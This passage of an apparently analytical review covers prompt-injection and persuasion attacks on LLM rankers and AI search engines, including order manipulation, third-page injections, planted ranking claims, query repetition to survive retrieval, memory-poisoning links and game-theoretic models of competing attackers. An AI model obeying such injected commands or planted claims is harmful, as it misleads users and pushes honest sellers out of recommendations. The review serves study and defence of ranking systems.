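The method may fail even on the model it was written for if the ranking prompt is unfamiliar. *GEO-Bench* compared 15 ways of rewriting or extending an entry, on 729 target items, and gave the optimizers the ranker's weights but not its prompt. Three optimizers, including the one from Xing and colleagues, gained an average of less than 0.3 places in a list of ten. Ordinary stylistic rewrites by a model without access to the ranker did better, and the six strongest gained between 0.7 and 1.1 places. The strongest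 method was a search that submitted candidate texts to the deployed system and kept the ones that ranked well. Querying the real ranker therefore seems more useful to an attacker than knowing its weights.

*GEO-Bench* also found that the evaluation script alone could change a method's measured gain five-fold, which is a reason to distrust comparisons between papers.

Plain commands also become much less effective when an entry has to pass through a search system. Yin and colleagues tested this in a pipeline where Qwen3-8B both reranked the products and generated the final answer. Commands in a product ranked tenth got it into the final three recommendations in about 44 percent of trials without retrieval and about 15 percent with it. The optimizers succeeded in about 2 percent of trials or fewer in both cases. Persuasive text written by a language model lost much less of its effect when retrieval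 was included.

### Changing only the order

An item's place in a listwise ranking can depend on where it appears in the model's input, even if the text is unchanged. In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026) treat this as a weakness that an attacker can exploit. They asked fine-tuned models to rank lists of 25 films, books or fashion items for a user, and chose one item from each list that the user did not later rate. The attacker could try up to 50 orderings of each list and keep the one that led the model to rank this item highest.

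An item counted as promoted if its average place was outside the top five but at least one ordering put it inside. When Llama-3.2-3B ranked films, 12 percent of items were promoted with 50 tries and about 2 percent with one. Across eight models, the rate reached 57 percent for books. The text of the book and fashion listings may have given the models less information, which would make position matter more. Larger models were not consistently harder to manipulate.

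In the film lists, items did best in the early-middle positions of the input and worse at the very start or the end. Zhang and colleagues tried five ways of telling the model to ignore the order, including a persona and a set of numbered rules, but the promotion rate stayed at 12 to 13 percent. Input order does not affect a model that scores each item alone.

Few sellers could carry out this attack, because it requires control over the input order. A business might have that control if it sends its own list to a shared ranking service, but a shop on a marketplace normally doesn't. A seller might still influence the order indirectly, since many systems pass entries to the model in the order the retriever ranked them. But the best position differs between stages. In the pipeline study, moving an injected product from sixth to tenth place in the input made the reranker more likely to favour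 it and the generator less likely to.

Order sensitivity can lower an honest entry's rank even without an attacker. It also makes attacks harder to measure, because the effect of a lucky input position can look like a successful injection when a test uses one fixed order. To address this, *GEO-Bench* shuffles each list ten times and takes the median rank before and after the edit.

Zhang and colleagues propose checking a ranker without attacking it, by shuffling the input and measuring how much the output changes. They treat instability as a sign that the ranker is exploitable. Across 24 combinations of model and product domain, stability and promotion rate had a correlation of −0.97, or −0.78 after accounting for the domain. This makes the check a promising way to compare whole systems.

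Shuffling a list a couple of times may be much less useful for finding the particular lists that are at risk. Du (2026), in *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, measured how much two models' rankings changed between two orderings of a list, and checked whether this predicted the changes under four new orderings of the same list. The correlations were weak, from −0.06 to 0.28. They rose to between 0.60 and 0.72 when the target also included the two original orderings, because the measurement was then partly predicting itself. An auditor who flags individual lists after a couple of shuffles would rely mostly on noise.

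### How far the results hold for newer models

The models in the main tests date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have rerun the pairwise and setwise tests on the leading models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from Caville and colleagues, who edited one web page in a fixed set of sources and asked two Claude models for a ranked list of restaurants, hotels or tours. The business on the edited page came first in 62 of 124 trials, with up to twenty revisions allowed in each. With the original pages, the same businesses never came first in 160 runs.

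Visible commands raised pages in the ranking much less than plain claims about the business's ranking placed in the same text. On a scale where 0 means no movement and 1 means a rise through the whole list, commands scored 0.38 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.04 on the newer Claude Sonnet 5, while claims scored 1.00 and 0.92. Sonnet sometimes recognised the commands as embedded instructions and named the page they came from. Each figure comes from only six trials, but the gap between commands and claims is too wide to dismiss.

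Sonnet was also harder to manipulate by other measures. Of the researchers' 23 techniques, none worked on Sonnet at the first attempt and 26 percent worked within twenty attempts, compared with 13 percent and 61 percent on Haiku. Texts developed against Haiku put the business first on Sonnet in about a fifth of replays. Texts developed against Sonnet worked on Haiku every time, though the researchers could test this in only one setting. The larger model was more resistant here, contrary to the trend among the 2025 models. However, the two models ran with different sampling and reasoning settings, so size or newness may not fully explain the difference.

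Studies outside ranking give mixed evidence on whether newer models resist injections better. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) put injections into weak scientific papers that models scored one at a time. GPT-5.4's scores rose by only 9.5 percent, and the GPT-5 family as a whole resisted much better than several other models. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of AI agents that encounter injections while carrying out tasks, found no steady improvement. Attacks succeeded in 26 percent of runs against GPT-5 and 13 percent against GPT-5.4, but in 42 percent against a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 34 percent against the much older GPT-4o-mini.

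The near-certain success of crude commands therefore probably doesn't extend to the most resistant new models. A competitor that plants claims instead can still take first place from its rivals, though it may need several attempts. Because a ranker may call its model thousands of times a day, operators also have a reason to choose small, cheap models. If an operator still uses Qwen3-8B or GPT-4.1-mini, attacks should succeed at rates close to those in the first table whenever an injected entry reaches the model.

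## What one attacker and several attackers do to AI search results

An injection that helps a seller when no one else uses it may help much less when every seller does. Nestaas and colleagues tested both situations in 2024 on commercial systems in public use at the time. Earlier work on attacking systems that fetch documents for a language model assumed a single attacker.

The researchers filled 50 test pages on their own site with invented cameras, books and news stories, and put injections in some of them. They asked two AI search systems, Bing Copilot and Perplexity, for recommendations. In separate tests, GPT-4 and Claude 3 chose between competing plugins, small services that a chatbot can call to fetch news or flight times. The researchers adapted simple injections from earlier work and did not search for the strongest possible text, so a determined seller might do better than these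 results suggest.

### One attacker

In the test with two similar cameras, Bing recommended the attacker's camera 2.5 times as often as its honest rival. This advantage came entirely from Bing recommending the rival less often, in at most 40 percent of answers (100 divided by 2.5), down from 100 percent.

Nestaas and colleagues also tested their invented cameras, which had no reputation, against real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended an invented camera 34.0 percent of the time without an injection and 59.4 percent of the time with a few hidden lines of injected text, slightly more than the 57.9 percent for the real cameras. The rates need not add up to 100 because one answer can recommend several cameras.

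The later version of the paper, from 2025, lists the real cameras' rate as 57.9 percent both before and after the attack. According to its appendix, these figures come from searches in which at least one invented camera always carried an injection. The 34.0 percent therefore seems to be the rate for honest invented cameras competing alongside an attacker, and the 57.9 percent seems to be one measurement printed twice. If so, the test shows that attackers did better than similar honest entries, but without an attack-free baseline it can't show how much anyone lost, including the real brands.

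In a test with books on Perplexity, every book, including the real ones, got fewer recommendations when three invented books carried injections than when only one did. The list with three injections was also longer, with seven books instead of four, so ordinary competition may explain some of the drop.

One test used the official website and the GitHub page of the researchers' own group, which both appeared in the top five results of an ordinary search. The GitHub page had a footnote stating that it was the only reliable source about the group. Perplexity's default model repeated this claim in all eight answers for which it had read the page, and seven of those answers did not cite the official site. Claude 3 Opus repeated the claim in all seven of its answers. Five of those cited the official site, four of them with a warning not to trust it.

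The user reads an accusation against the rival as if it were the search system's own finding, and may remember it when the rival's name comes up again. This is a different kind of harm from losing a place in a list.

The damage to rivals also depends on how the user phrases the request. When the user asked for the best camera and the injection used similar words, Bing mentioned only the attacker's camera in 36 percent of answers, compared with at most 9 percent otherwise. Attackers can easily exploit this by guessing what shoppers are likely to type.

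### Injections on a third page

An injection on one page can promote another page. To test this, Nestaas and colleagues made several fake news sites and put an injection on one of them to promote another, the Nachmittag Post, with instructions for the model to ignore the rest. They counted an attempt as successful only if Bing cited news only from the Nachmittag Post. This worked at most 25 percent of the time on Bing, compared with 95 to 100 percent for injections on a product's own page, and more often on Perplexity than on Bing.

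The low rate on Bing may reflect the difficulty of the goal, which was to exclude every other news site at once. Injections to exclude a single story succeeded about as often as direct attacks. In another test, the injection contained an instruction to leave out the Nachmittag Post, and Bing replied that it could not summarise the paper's news "due to certain restrictions". A reader who saw that message would have little reason to suspect that another website had caused it.

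In ordinary search optimization, site owners have many ways to raise their own pages, but Nestaas and colleagues know of no clear way to push a competitor's page down other than removing links to it.

A third page also gives the attacker deniability. In 80 percent of the successful attacks, Bing's answer did not mention the page that contained the injection, so the user had no link to it. An investigator who did find the page still would not know who was behind it, because the site that benefits has nothing suspicious on it. Its owner could blame an overenthusiastic fan, or a rival trying to frame the site. The second excuse is plausible because, in ordinary search, a company can use banned techniques to boost a competitor in the hope that the search engine will punish the competitor.

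The third page does not need to rank well. In half of the tested searches on popular topics, Bing Copilot read at least one page ranked below tenth in Bing's ordinary results. In the main news test, the attack worked best when it was on the last page the model read.

Caville and colleagues provide more recent evidence, although they did not present their work as a test of third-page attacks. In six of their eight combinations of query and Claude model, the page they edited was an independent blog or guide that mentioned the business they wanted to promote. They then replayed each text that had put a business first, using ten new sessions per text. The business came first again in 94 percent of sessions on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58 percent on Claude Sonnet 5. When it lost first place on Sonnet, it most often disappeared from the list.

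In seven of the eight combinations, the promoted business was not in the original answer. Each query asked for a list of three or five businesses, so if the list kept its length, each successful attack in those seven pushed a real business off it. The study tracked only the promoted business, so its results do not show which businesses lost their places.

An attacker may not need a page in the search results. Microsoft (2026) found numerous real attempts at what it calls AI recommendation poisoning. A link opens the user's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, which includes an instruction to remember a certain company as the best one to recommend. In Microsoft's example, a button hides such an instruction promoting a cloud computing provider. Strictly speaking, this is not an injection, because the text is not in any competing entry. But it could harm rivals more than an injection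 would, since it may affect every later answer that draws on the assistant's memory.

### Four listings and up to four attackers

To find out what happens when attacks compete, Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing for a recommendation among four invented camera listings and Perplexity for one among four invented book listings. They varied the number of listings with injections in each set from zero to four. Perplexity lets users choose which language model writes the answer.

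This is a prisoner's dilemma only if a listing gains by attacking however many of the other three already do, and all four do worse when everyone attacks than when nobody does. Comparing attackers with honest listings in the same answers does not show whether a listing gains by attacking, because an honest listing that starts to attack adds another injection to the model's input, which can change how the model treats all four.

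The paper's charts show four unexplained differences for each system. They most plausibly measure how much a listing's recommendation rate changes when it stops being honest and joins the attackers, which is the comparison needed for the first condition. The table gives these differences in percentage points.

| Others already attacking | Bing Copilot | Perplexity, default model | Perplexity, Mistral Large | Perplexity, Claude 3 Opus |
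|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | +18 | −5 |
| One | +32 | +26 | +29 | +17 |
| Two | +28 | +41 | +28 | −7 |
| Three | −16 | −5 | −32 | −99 |

Recommendation rates must fall between 0 and 100 percent, so these differences also limit the rates themselves. On Bing, a lone attacker's camera was recommended exactly as often as it would have been with no attacks. Direct attacks on Bing succeeded 95 to 100 percent of the time, so the rate with no attacks was probably about as high. When one owner attacked, each of the other cameras was recommended at most 68 percent of the time, because a second attacker gained 32 points by joining and could not exceed 100. Owners who did not attack therefore lost at least 27 points. When two owners attacked, the remaining cameras were each recommended at most 72 percent of the time. When all four attacked, each camera was recommended at most 84 percent of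 the time.

The second condition holds on Bing because when all four owners attack, they all end up below where they started. The first condition fails because the first attacker's own recommendation rate doesn't rise, and the last honest owner would lose 16 points by attacking. If owners cared only about how often Bing recommended their cameras, three attackers and one honest owner would be a stable outcome, since each attacker would also lose 28 points by stopping. The default Perplexity model and Mistral Large lead to the same outcome, although a difference as small as the default model's 5 points could be noise.

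Nestaas and colleagues still conclude that an honest owner has a reason to attack no matter how many others already do, because attacking raises its rate above its competitors'. A seller may care more about this relative position than about the rate itself, since most shoppers buy only one camera.

Suppose sales are proportional to each camera's share of all recommendations. With no attack, each of the four cameras has a quarter. A lone attacker on Bing has about a third or more, because its rivals appear in fewer answers. As long as attackers appear more often than honest cameras, an attacker has at least a quarter of the recommendations and an honest camera at most a quarter, so attacking never lowers a camera's share and usually raises it. Similarly, when a Perplexity answer recommended only one book, that book nearly always carried an injection.

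But if all four sellers attack, each camera's share returns to a quarter, and the sellers lose sales as a group only if some shoppers buy nothing when the answer recommends fewer cameras. On Bing, then, a seller can gain share by attacking alone, but attacks by all four lower the rates at which their cameras are recommended. A seller faces a true dilemma only if its profit depends on both its share and its rate, which is plausible for cameras, but the experiment didn't test this.

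*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* assumes the dilemma and models it as a repeated game among the same competitors.

Nestaas and colleagues also ran the test with five cameras instead of four, with Bing's "creative" mode, and with three wordings of the request. The general tendency held. Injections usually helped the cameras that carried them, and all the cameras did worse as more of them carried injections.

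### When attacks cancel each other out

Claude 3 Opus behaved differently from the other models, often declining to recommend anything when it met several injections. On the same reading of the chart, each honest book got at most 83 percent when one book attacked. When three books attacked, the last honest book got at least 99 percent, while the attackers got at most 93. When all four attacked, every book fell to 1 percent or less.

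The second and third attacks were a positive externality for the last book without an injection. Together they restored at least 16 points of what it may have lost to the first attack. Attacking too would have been a mistake for its owner, whether the goal was rate or share. A likely explanation is that one injection can pass for a genuine instruction, while several that each call for a different book to be the only recommendation contradict one another and are easier to recognise as attacks.

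The scoring may overstate how well the honest book did. If an answer contained no sentence that clearly recommended a product, the researchers counted the pages it cited instead. Some of that 99 percent could therefore be answers in which Claude declined to recommend anything but still cited the honest page, which would be worth less to a seller than a recommendation.

The plugin tests show cancellation more clearly. Three news plugins each drew on a single source, such as the BBC or CNN, and a fourth, neutral plugin combined several. An attacking plugin's description accused the makers of the other plugins of serious wrongdoing. When only one plugin attacked, it became up to 7.2 times as likely to be chosen as the other news plugins, and in some cases its selection rate rose from zero to over 90 percent. By contrast, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus chose a plugin that praised itself in ordinary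 terms about as often as one with a plain description.

Claude 3 Opus, which chose at most one plugin per request, preferred the neutral plugin when no plugin attacked. A single attack could override that preference. When several plugins attacked, Claude went back to the neutral plugin or chose none. A single attacker would thus be a greater threat to the neutral plugin's owner than several attackers.

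The single-source plugins had almost nothing to lose by attacking, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma for them. Claude rarely chose them, whether they were all honest or all attacking, and each could gain only by being the sole attacker. An operator who saw Claude return to the neutral plugin might conclude that the system was robust, but the result would hold only while at least two rivals kept attacking.

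GPT-4 Turbo could pick several plugins at once, and it mostly ignored the neutral one. According to Nestaas and colleagues, the other three always had an incentive to attack, but GPT-4 Turbo chose them less often overall when several attacked. Of all their tests, this one comes closest to a textbook prisoner's dilemma.

The payoffs therefore depend on how a particular model reacts to conflicting injections. Sellers usually can't observe this, and the operator can quickly change it by switching models. If a seller thinks its rivals will attack, it is better off holding back if it expects the model to behave like Claude, but attacking if it expects the model to behave like GPT-4 Turbo.

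### From test pages to live search

In the tests with several attackers, the model received every injected page because each request named the test site and the products to look for, which real shoppers don't do. The pages were also very short, and Bing was then passing only about 400 characters of each to its model, so an injection could make up much of the text the model received about a camera. By April 11, 2024, Bing had begun to pass thousands of characters per page, and Nestaas and colleagues found that their code no longer gave the same results.

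The researchers had told the affected companies about the attacks in March 2024, and Microsoft added protections to Bing. The exact percentages were therefore measured on systems that no longer exist. They also cover only recommendations, and nobody measured what a lost recommendation cost in sales.

In the same year as Nestaas and colleagues, Samuel Pfrommer and colleagues published a similar attack on AI search, in which one language model writes candidate injections, tries them on the target system and refines the ones that do best. Yin and colleagues retested it in 2026 on products that had ranked tenth. The attack got the product into the final three recommendations in about 57 percent of trials when the researchers skipped retrieval, but in about 40 percent when the product had to pass through the whole search. The retriever dropped only 12 percent of these products. The reranker caused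 many of the other failures, because it often placed a product between sixth and tenth, and the generator read only the top five.

One kind of attack did slightly better in the full pipeline, where its success rate rose from about 50 to about 54 percent. The attack text repeated the shopper's query several times, so the retriever scored it as a close match.

Yin and colleagues attacked one product at a time, but their figures suggest how retrieval would change a contest between several attackers. If four sellers used blunt commands and each independently had a 59 percent chance of staying in the retriever's top ten, all four would reach the reranker only about 12 percent of the time (0.59⁴). In most searches, two or three would. The collapse seen when all four books carried attacks under Claude 3 Opus would then be rare, and the reranker would usually see a mix of products with and without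 attacks. Cameras without attacks did worse on Bing in that kind of mix.

When the text repeated the query, about 95 percent of products stayed in the top ten, and all four would reach the reranker about 81 percent of the time. As sellers learn which text survives retrieval, their products will therefore reach the reranker together more often. These sellers will also be using persuasion, which looks less like an attack to a model.

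There is less evidence on several persuasive sellers acting at once, and none of the studies varies the number of attackers one at a time. Caville and colleagues cite a finding from C-SEO Bench, which tested legitimate rewriting, that one content provider's gain may not persist when several optimise at once.

In *Toolflation*, the market experiment by Tang and colleagues, the most aggressive sellers' claims also cancelled each other out, but the buyers had no neutral plugin to return to and no obvious command to reject. An honest seller in such a market could not count on recovering as the last honest book did under Claude 3 Opus.

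## When competitors would refrain from attacking

Two camera makers that compete in the same ranking every week have a reason not to attack that is missing from a single contest, since the other maker may retaliate. Xiyang Hu's *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, first posted in January 2025 and later a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, works out when the threat of retaliation is enough to deter both makers.

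### Four numbers and four payoffs

In the model, two sellers offer identical products and share a market worth 1 in each period. Each period, both decide at the same time whether to attack, and afterwards each sees what the other did. Their payoffs depend on four numbers:

- *p*, the probability that an attack succeeds
- *c*, the cost of an attack, as a share of the market's value in one period
- β, the share of the market that is left when both attacks succeed, since bad recommendations drive shoppers away
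- δ, the discount factor, which is the weight from 0 to 1 that a seller puts on the next period's profit relative to this period's

If neither seller attacks, each gets half the market, so R = 1/2. A seller that attacks alone takes the whole market if the attack succeeds and keeps its half if it fails, and pays the cost either way:

T = *p* + (1 − *p*)/2 − *c*

The honest seller on the other side keeps its half only if the attack fails, so S = (1 − *p*)/2.

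When both attack, a seller can earn something in three ways. Both attacks succeed with probability *p*², and the two split a market of size β. With probability *p*(1 − *p*), only its own attack succeeds and it takes everything. With probability (1 − *p*)², both fail and each keeps half. Adding these up and subtracting the cost gives

Q = β*p*²/2 + *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)²/2 − *c* = 1/2 − (1 − β)*p*²/2 − *c*

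If *p* = 0.8, *c* = 0.1 and β = 0.5, then R = 0.5, T = 0.8, S = 0.1 and Q = 0.24. A seller earns more by attacking, whether its rival is honest (0.8 instead of 0.5) or also attacks (0.24 instead of 0.1). But if both attack, each earns less than half of what it would if both refrained, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. It stops being one if attacks cost too much, because a seller under attack would then lose more by attacking back than by not doing so.

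### Permanent retaliation and tit-for-tat

Hu first supposes that each seller refrains until the other attacks, and then attacks in every period for ever. A seller that always refrains earns R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A seller that attacks earns T once and Q from then on, or T + δQ/(1 − δ). Refraining pays at least as well when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − Q) = (*p* − 2*c*)/(*p* + (1 − β)*p*²)

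In the example, the attacker gains 0.3 immediately but loses 0.26 in every later period, so it would refrain from attacking only if its discount factor δ were at least 0.536.

Tit-for-tat is milder. Each seller copies what the other did last time, so a seller that attacks once and then behaves suffers one attack in return. It gains 0.3 now and loses R − S = 0.4 in the next period. Restraint then needs

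δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 1 − 2*c*/*p*

which is 0.75 in the example. The shrinkage β has dropped out. The two sellers never attack in the same period, so the market never shrinks, and the fear of spoiling it does nothing to hold them back. For a seller with a δ between 0.35 and 0.75, the best plan against tit-for-tat is to attack for one period and then stop. Below 0.35, it does better to attack for ever.

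These figures assume that a seller pays *c* in every period in which it attacks. A hidden line of text can stay on a page for months, so a single payment may be more realistic. Hu also works out that case, which in the example raises the δ needed under permanent retaliation from 0.536 to 0.652.

A δ above the threshold makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each maker expects the other to attack in every period, both do better by attacking, however patient they are.

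The length of a period also affects how demanding a threshold is. A seller that discounts profits by 10 percent a year has a weekly δ of about 0.998, far above a threshold of 0.75. If there is also a 5 percent chance each week that the contest ends, say because the seller leaves the market, its δ falls to about 0.95. Most established sellers would still meet the threshold. So if restraint fails among them, the reason is probably that they can't see one another's attacks, or that some of them have little to lose from retaliation, more than impatience.

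### What p and c might be in practice

Hu takes values of *p* from published attacks, including the direct and third-page injections of Nestaas and colleagues. Hu also converts the average ranks reached by StealthRank, an attack Hu helped develop, into values of *p* with the formula (*K* − *r*)/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the length of the list and *r* is the average rank. This gives values between 0.80 and 0.95.

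That conversion overstates the attack's success. It assigns a *p* of 0.5 to an average rank of 5.5, which is what chance alone would produce in a list of ten. The model's *p* should be the probability of winning the whole market, which a rise of a few places does not measure.

More recent tests give lower figures. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) fed manipulated web content to search agents built on 13 models. The overall success rate ranged from zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31 percent on Gemini 3 Flash.

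Hu bases *c* on the computing bills for Pfrommer and colleagues' experiments, which were roughly $15 to $450 depending on the provider. If a group of queries earns between $1,000 and $100,000 per period, *c* lies between 0.00015 and 0.45. Hu offers this range only as a guide. The low end seems more plausible, because one seller working on one page would presumably spend less than a research team running a whole experiment.

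As the cost *c* approaches zero, the threshold for tit-for-tat approaches 1, and no seller is patient enough. Permanent retaliation can still deter attacks at *c* = 0, with a threshold of 0.714 for *p* = 0.8 and β = 0.5, but only because the market shrinks. Hu bases the assumption that β is below 1 on the experiment by Nestaas and colleagues. That experiment did not measure sales, so the size of β is a guess.

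### Why weaker attacks can make restraint harder

In Hu's model, a defence that makes attacks fail more often can make them more tempting. Suppose a weaker attack also costs less, with *c* = 0.1*p*, and β is still 0.5. If a defence cuts *p* from 0.8 to 0.4, the δ needed for competitors to refrain under permanent retaliation rises from 0.571 to 0.667.

The defence weakens the threat of retaliation proportionally more than the temptation to attack. It halves the one-time gain from attacking, from 0.32 to 0.16, but cuts the later loss per period from retaliation by two thirds, from 0.24 to 0.08, because both attacks succeed together in 16 percent of periods instead of 64.

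The result depends on what is assumed about costs. With a fixed cost of 0.1, the same defence lowers the required δ from 0.536 to 0.417, because the cost takes up a larger share of the smaller gain. With a fixed cost of 0.02, the required δ is 0.679 at *p* = 0.8, rises to a peak of about 0.754 as *p* falls to about 0.33, and declines as *p* falls further. The 31 percent for Gemini 3 Flash is close to the value of *p* at this peak.

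Platforms can still have reason to defend against strong attacks. In the example with *c* = 0.1*p*, the defence backfires only for sellers whose δ lies between 0.571 and 0.667. These sellers would refrain without the defence but attack with it, so each earns 0.42 instead of 0.5. More patient sellers refrain in both cases. Less patient sellers attack in both cases, so the defence doesn't undermine any restraint, and it raises what each earns from 0.26 to 0.42.

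### The futile defense region

Hu then lets the attacker choose how strong an attack to build. With δ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1*p*, refraining for ever is worth 1.25. An attack with *p* = 0.8, followed by permanent retaliation, is worth 1.21, so refraining is better. But the value of attacking peaks at 1.29 when *p* = 1/3, so this weaker attack is better than refraining.

Capping success rates at 80 or even 50 percent would therefore change nothing, because the attacker already prefers a lower rate. Hu calls caps above 1/3 a futile defense region. Even a cap of 10 percent leaves attacking worth 1.27. No cap above zero restores restraint here, because very weak attacks are nearly free and draw almost no punishment.

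The problem with this argument is that the calculation gives both sellers the same *p*, so a seller that chooses a weak attack also faces weak retaliation, though its rival has no reason to hold back. With these payoffs, a stronger attack always earns more in the current period, whatever the other seller does, so once fighting starts both should use the strongest attack the cap allows. At a cap of 0.8, a seller that attacked first could then expect 1.21 at best, and restraint would survive. It would fail only under caps below about 0.67. On this reading, a moderate cap can do harm, as in the earlier example, rather than having no effect. Hu does study sellers with different values of *p*, but treats those values as fixed traits rather than choices.

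### When one seller has more to gain

Both sellers must be willing to refrain, so if they differ, the result depends on the seller more tempted to attack. Hu shows that this is the seller with the higher success rate, the lower cost or the lower δ, if they differ in only one of these. If they differ in more than one, we have to weigh the effects together, since a seller with better technology might also pay more to use it.

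For success rates, the condition for seller 1 under permanent retaliation is

δ₁ ≥ (*p*₁ − 2*c*)/(*p*₂ + (1 − β)*p*₁*p*₂)

and the condition for seller 2 swaps the two rates. The rival's success rate is in the denominator because it determines how much retaliation hurts. Let *c* = 0.1 and β = 0.5 again, and let the stronger seller succeed 80 percent of the time. If its rival does too, it needs a δ of 0.536. If the rival succeeds 60 percent of the time, it needs 0.714. If the rival manages only 40 percent, the formula gives 1.07, which no seller can have. The stronger seller now earns 0.52 when both attack, more than the 0.5 it gets from peace, so retaliation is no threat to it at all.

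A filter can therefore encourage attacks. If it catches one seller's crude commands but misses another's polished persuasion, it widens the gap between them, and the second seller no longer has a reason to refrain from attacking.

Hu suggests that platforms watch the most capable attackers most closely, such as larger content providers. Capability is a sensible criterion under the model, but size may be a poor predictor of who is tempted to attack, because a large seller often has the most to lose if sellers attack each other.

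### More than two sellers

Most rankings have more than two competitors, and Hu extends the model to *N* sellers. The formula for what each earns when all of them attack contains an error. For two sellers, it gives a term of 2*p*(1 − *p*) where the two-seller model has *p*(1 − *p*), because it counts every case in which some attacker wins but leaves out the chance that a given attacker is among the winners. The payoffs can therefore add up to more than the market is worth. With *p* = 0.5 and β = 0.5, two attackers would earn a combined 1.375 from a market worth 1, before costs.

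The correction that follows is the present author's own and does not appear in Hu's paper. If exactly *k* of the *N* attacks succeed, a given seller is among the winners with probability *k*/*N* and then gets 1/*k* of the market, so its expected share is 1/*N*. The same holds if no attack succeeds. If all of them succeed, the share is β/*N*. Therefore

Q = (1 − (1 − β)*p*ᴺ)/*N* − *c*

A seller that attacks while all the others refrain gets

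T = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*N* − *c*

and R is 1/*N*. For two sellers, these match the original payoffs. The table uses *p* = 0.8, *c* = 0.02 and β = 0.5, with permanent retaliation by everyone.

| Sellers | All refrain (R) | One attacks alone (T) | All attack (Q) | Required δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.880 | 0.320 | 0.679 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.830 | 0.179 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.075 | 0.965 |

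A lone attacker earns almost as much against nine rivals as against one, but gives up much less honest income. Retaliation also costs it less, because the market shrinks only if every attack succeeds, which happens about 11 percent of the time with ten attackers. The assumption that every attack must succeed favors attackers. If the market shrank whenever two or more attacks succeeded, the required δ would be lower, at 0.804 for four sellers and 0.909 for ten, but would still rise with the number of sellers.

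Tit-for-tat fails to deter attacks in larger groups. A lone attacker among four sellers earns 0.58 in one period, while an honest seller earns 0.25. Even if the others took away the attacker's entire income in the next period, it would still have earned more over the two periods than by staying honest.

The error in the printed formula would raise the δ that two sellers need to 0.95, from the 0.679 given by Hu's own two-seller theorem. The formula would also have four sellers earn 0.27 each if they all attacked, more than the 0.25 each earns if they all refrain, so there would be no dilemma.

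Hu reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion about large numbers: once there are many attackers, adding more makes restraint easier to sustain. Hu's calculation holds the number of sellers fixed and raises the number who attack at the same time, so each attacker gains less because more of them share the prize. The direction of this effect is right even after the correction. With ten sellers, the required δ falls from 0.965 for one attacker to 0.759 for five. But restraint has already broken down by the time five sellers are attacking. To sustain it, each seller must be deterred from attacking alone, which is when the temptation is largest.

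In experiments with ten products, the first attacker fared as the model predicts. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three commercial language models to recommend one skincare product from a list with one well-known brand and nine invented ones. When one invented brand added a line claiming clinical proof, it won about 80 percent of the recommendations. When three invented brands added such a line, each won 15 percent on average, and when all nine did, the average fell to 0.7 percent. Gains also shrank as more competitors adopted the same method in Puerto and colleagues' tests of legitimate rewriting, although most of those methods had little effect even for a lone adopter.

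### Can a seller tell that a rival attacked?

Sellers can retaliate only if they know when a rival has attacked. Hu assumes that they always know, and defends this as the most favorable case for restraint, since noisy signals would make restraint harder to sustain. Hu notes that in practice sellers see rankings, citations and traffic, and have to guess the cause.

Those signals are very noisy. Rand Fishkin of the market research company SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai had 600 volunteers run 12 prompts nearly 3,000 times on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI, according to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI each returned the same list of brands in fewer than 1 in 100 repeated runs, and in the same order in fewer than 1 in 1,000.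 The share of answers that mentioned a brand was steadier over many runs. A camera maker that sampled hundreds of answers could notice that it was being mentioned less often, but it wouldn't know whether a rival had injected text, written a better product page or benefited from a model update.

A small extension of the model lets the rival miss some attacks but retaliate forever once it notices one. With *p* = 0.8, *c* = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the required δ rises from 0.536 if the rival notices every attack to 0.70 if it notices half of them and 0.92 if it notices a tenth. False alarms would also trigger retaliation. If ordinary fluctuation looked like an attack in 2 percent of weeks, permanent retaliation would start after about a year on average, even if nobody had attacked. Tit-for-tat ends retaliation sooner, but it deters almost no one when costs are low.

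A seller that is sure it was attacked may still not know whom to punish, for example when a third page carries the injection. Commercial services make the attacker even harder to identify. *GEOHunter* (2026) traced one operation, with 1,985 accounts and an estimated 466,357 placements, that publishes promotional articles for paying clients on three Chinese platforms. Across nine AI search systems, the researchers attributed between 4.5 and 20 percent of the cited pages they retrieved to this network, depending on how strict a standard they used. A single seller has far less data and would also have to find out which rival had paid.

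### Products that aren't identical

The two sellers in the model split the market equally when neither attacks, so each has half of it to lose. Where products differ in fame or quality, some sellers have almost no market share to lose, so the threat of retaliation does little to deter them.

Chu and Hou's experiment is a clear case in which competitors would not refrain. With neutral descriptions and identical specifications, the models recommended the well-known brand in all 670 valid trials, so the nine invented brands got no recommendations when none of them attacked. When all nine used the persuasive line, they won about 6 percent of recommendations between them. Each was slightly better off than when none attacked, so they would not refrain however patient they were. By the strict definition, this isn't a prisoner's dilemma for the nine, although Chu and Hou call it one because the gain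 per brand nearly vanishes as others join in.

Invented brands also gained nothing by holding out while others attacked. In 1,414 trials in which at least one invented brand used the line and at least one did not, the models never recommended an invented brand without it. The first attack reduced the well-known brand's share of recommendations from 100 percent to about 20 percent. Because the harm here came from unknown sellers, a platform that reserved its closest scrutiny for big names would have focused on the brand being harmed.

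Sellers of low-quality products, like obscure sellers, have few honest sales to lose by attacking. In the tool markets that Tang and colleagues built, the weak tools could answer fewer than a tenth of the questions, and no buyer chose them when every tool had its vendor's original description. After the Gemini sellers inflated their claims, buyers chose the weak tools between 867 and 1,926 times out of roughly 7,200 choices in each market.

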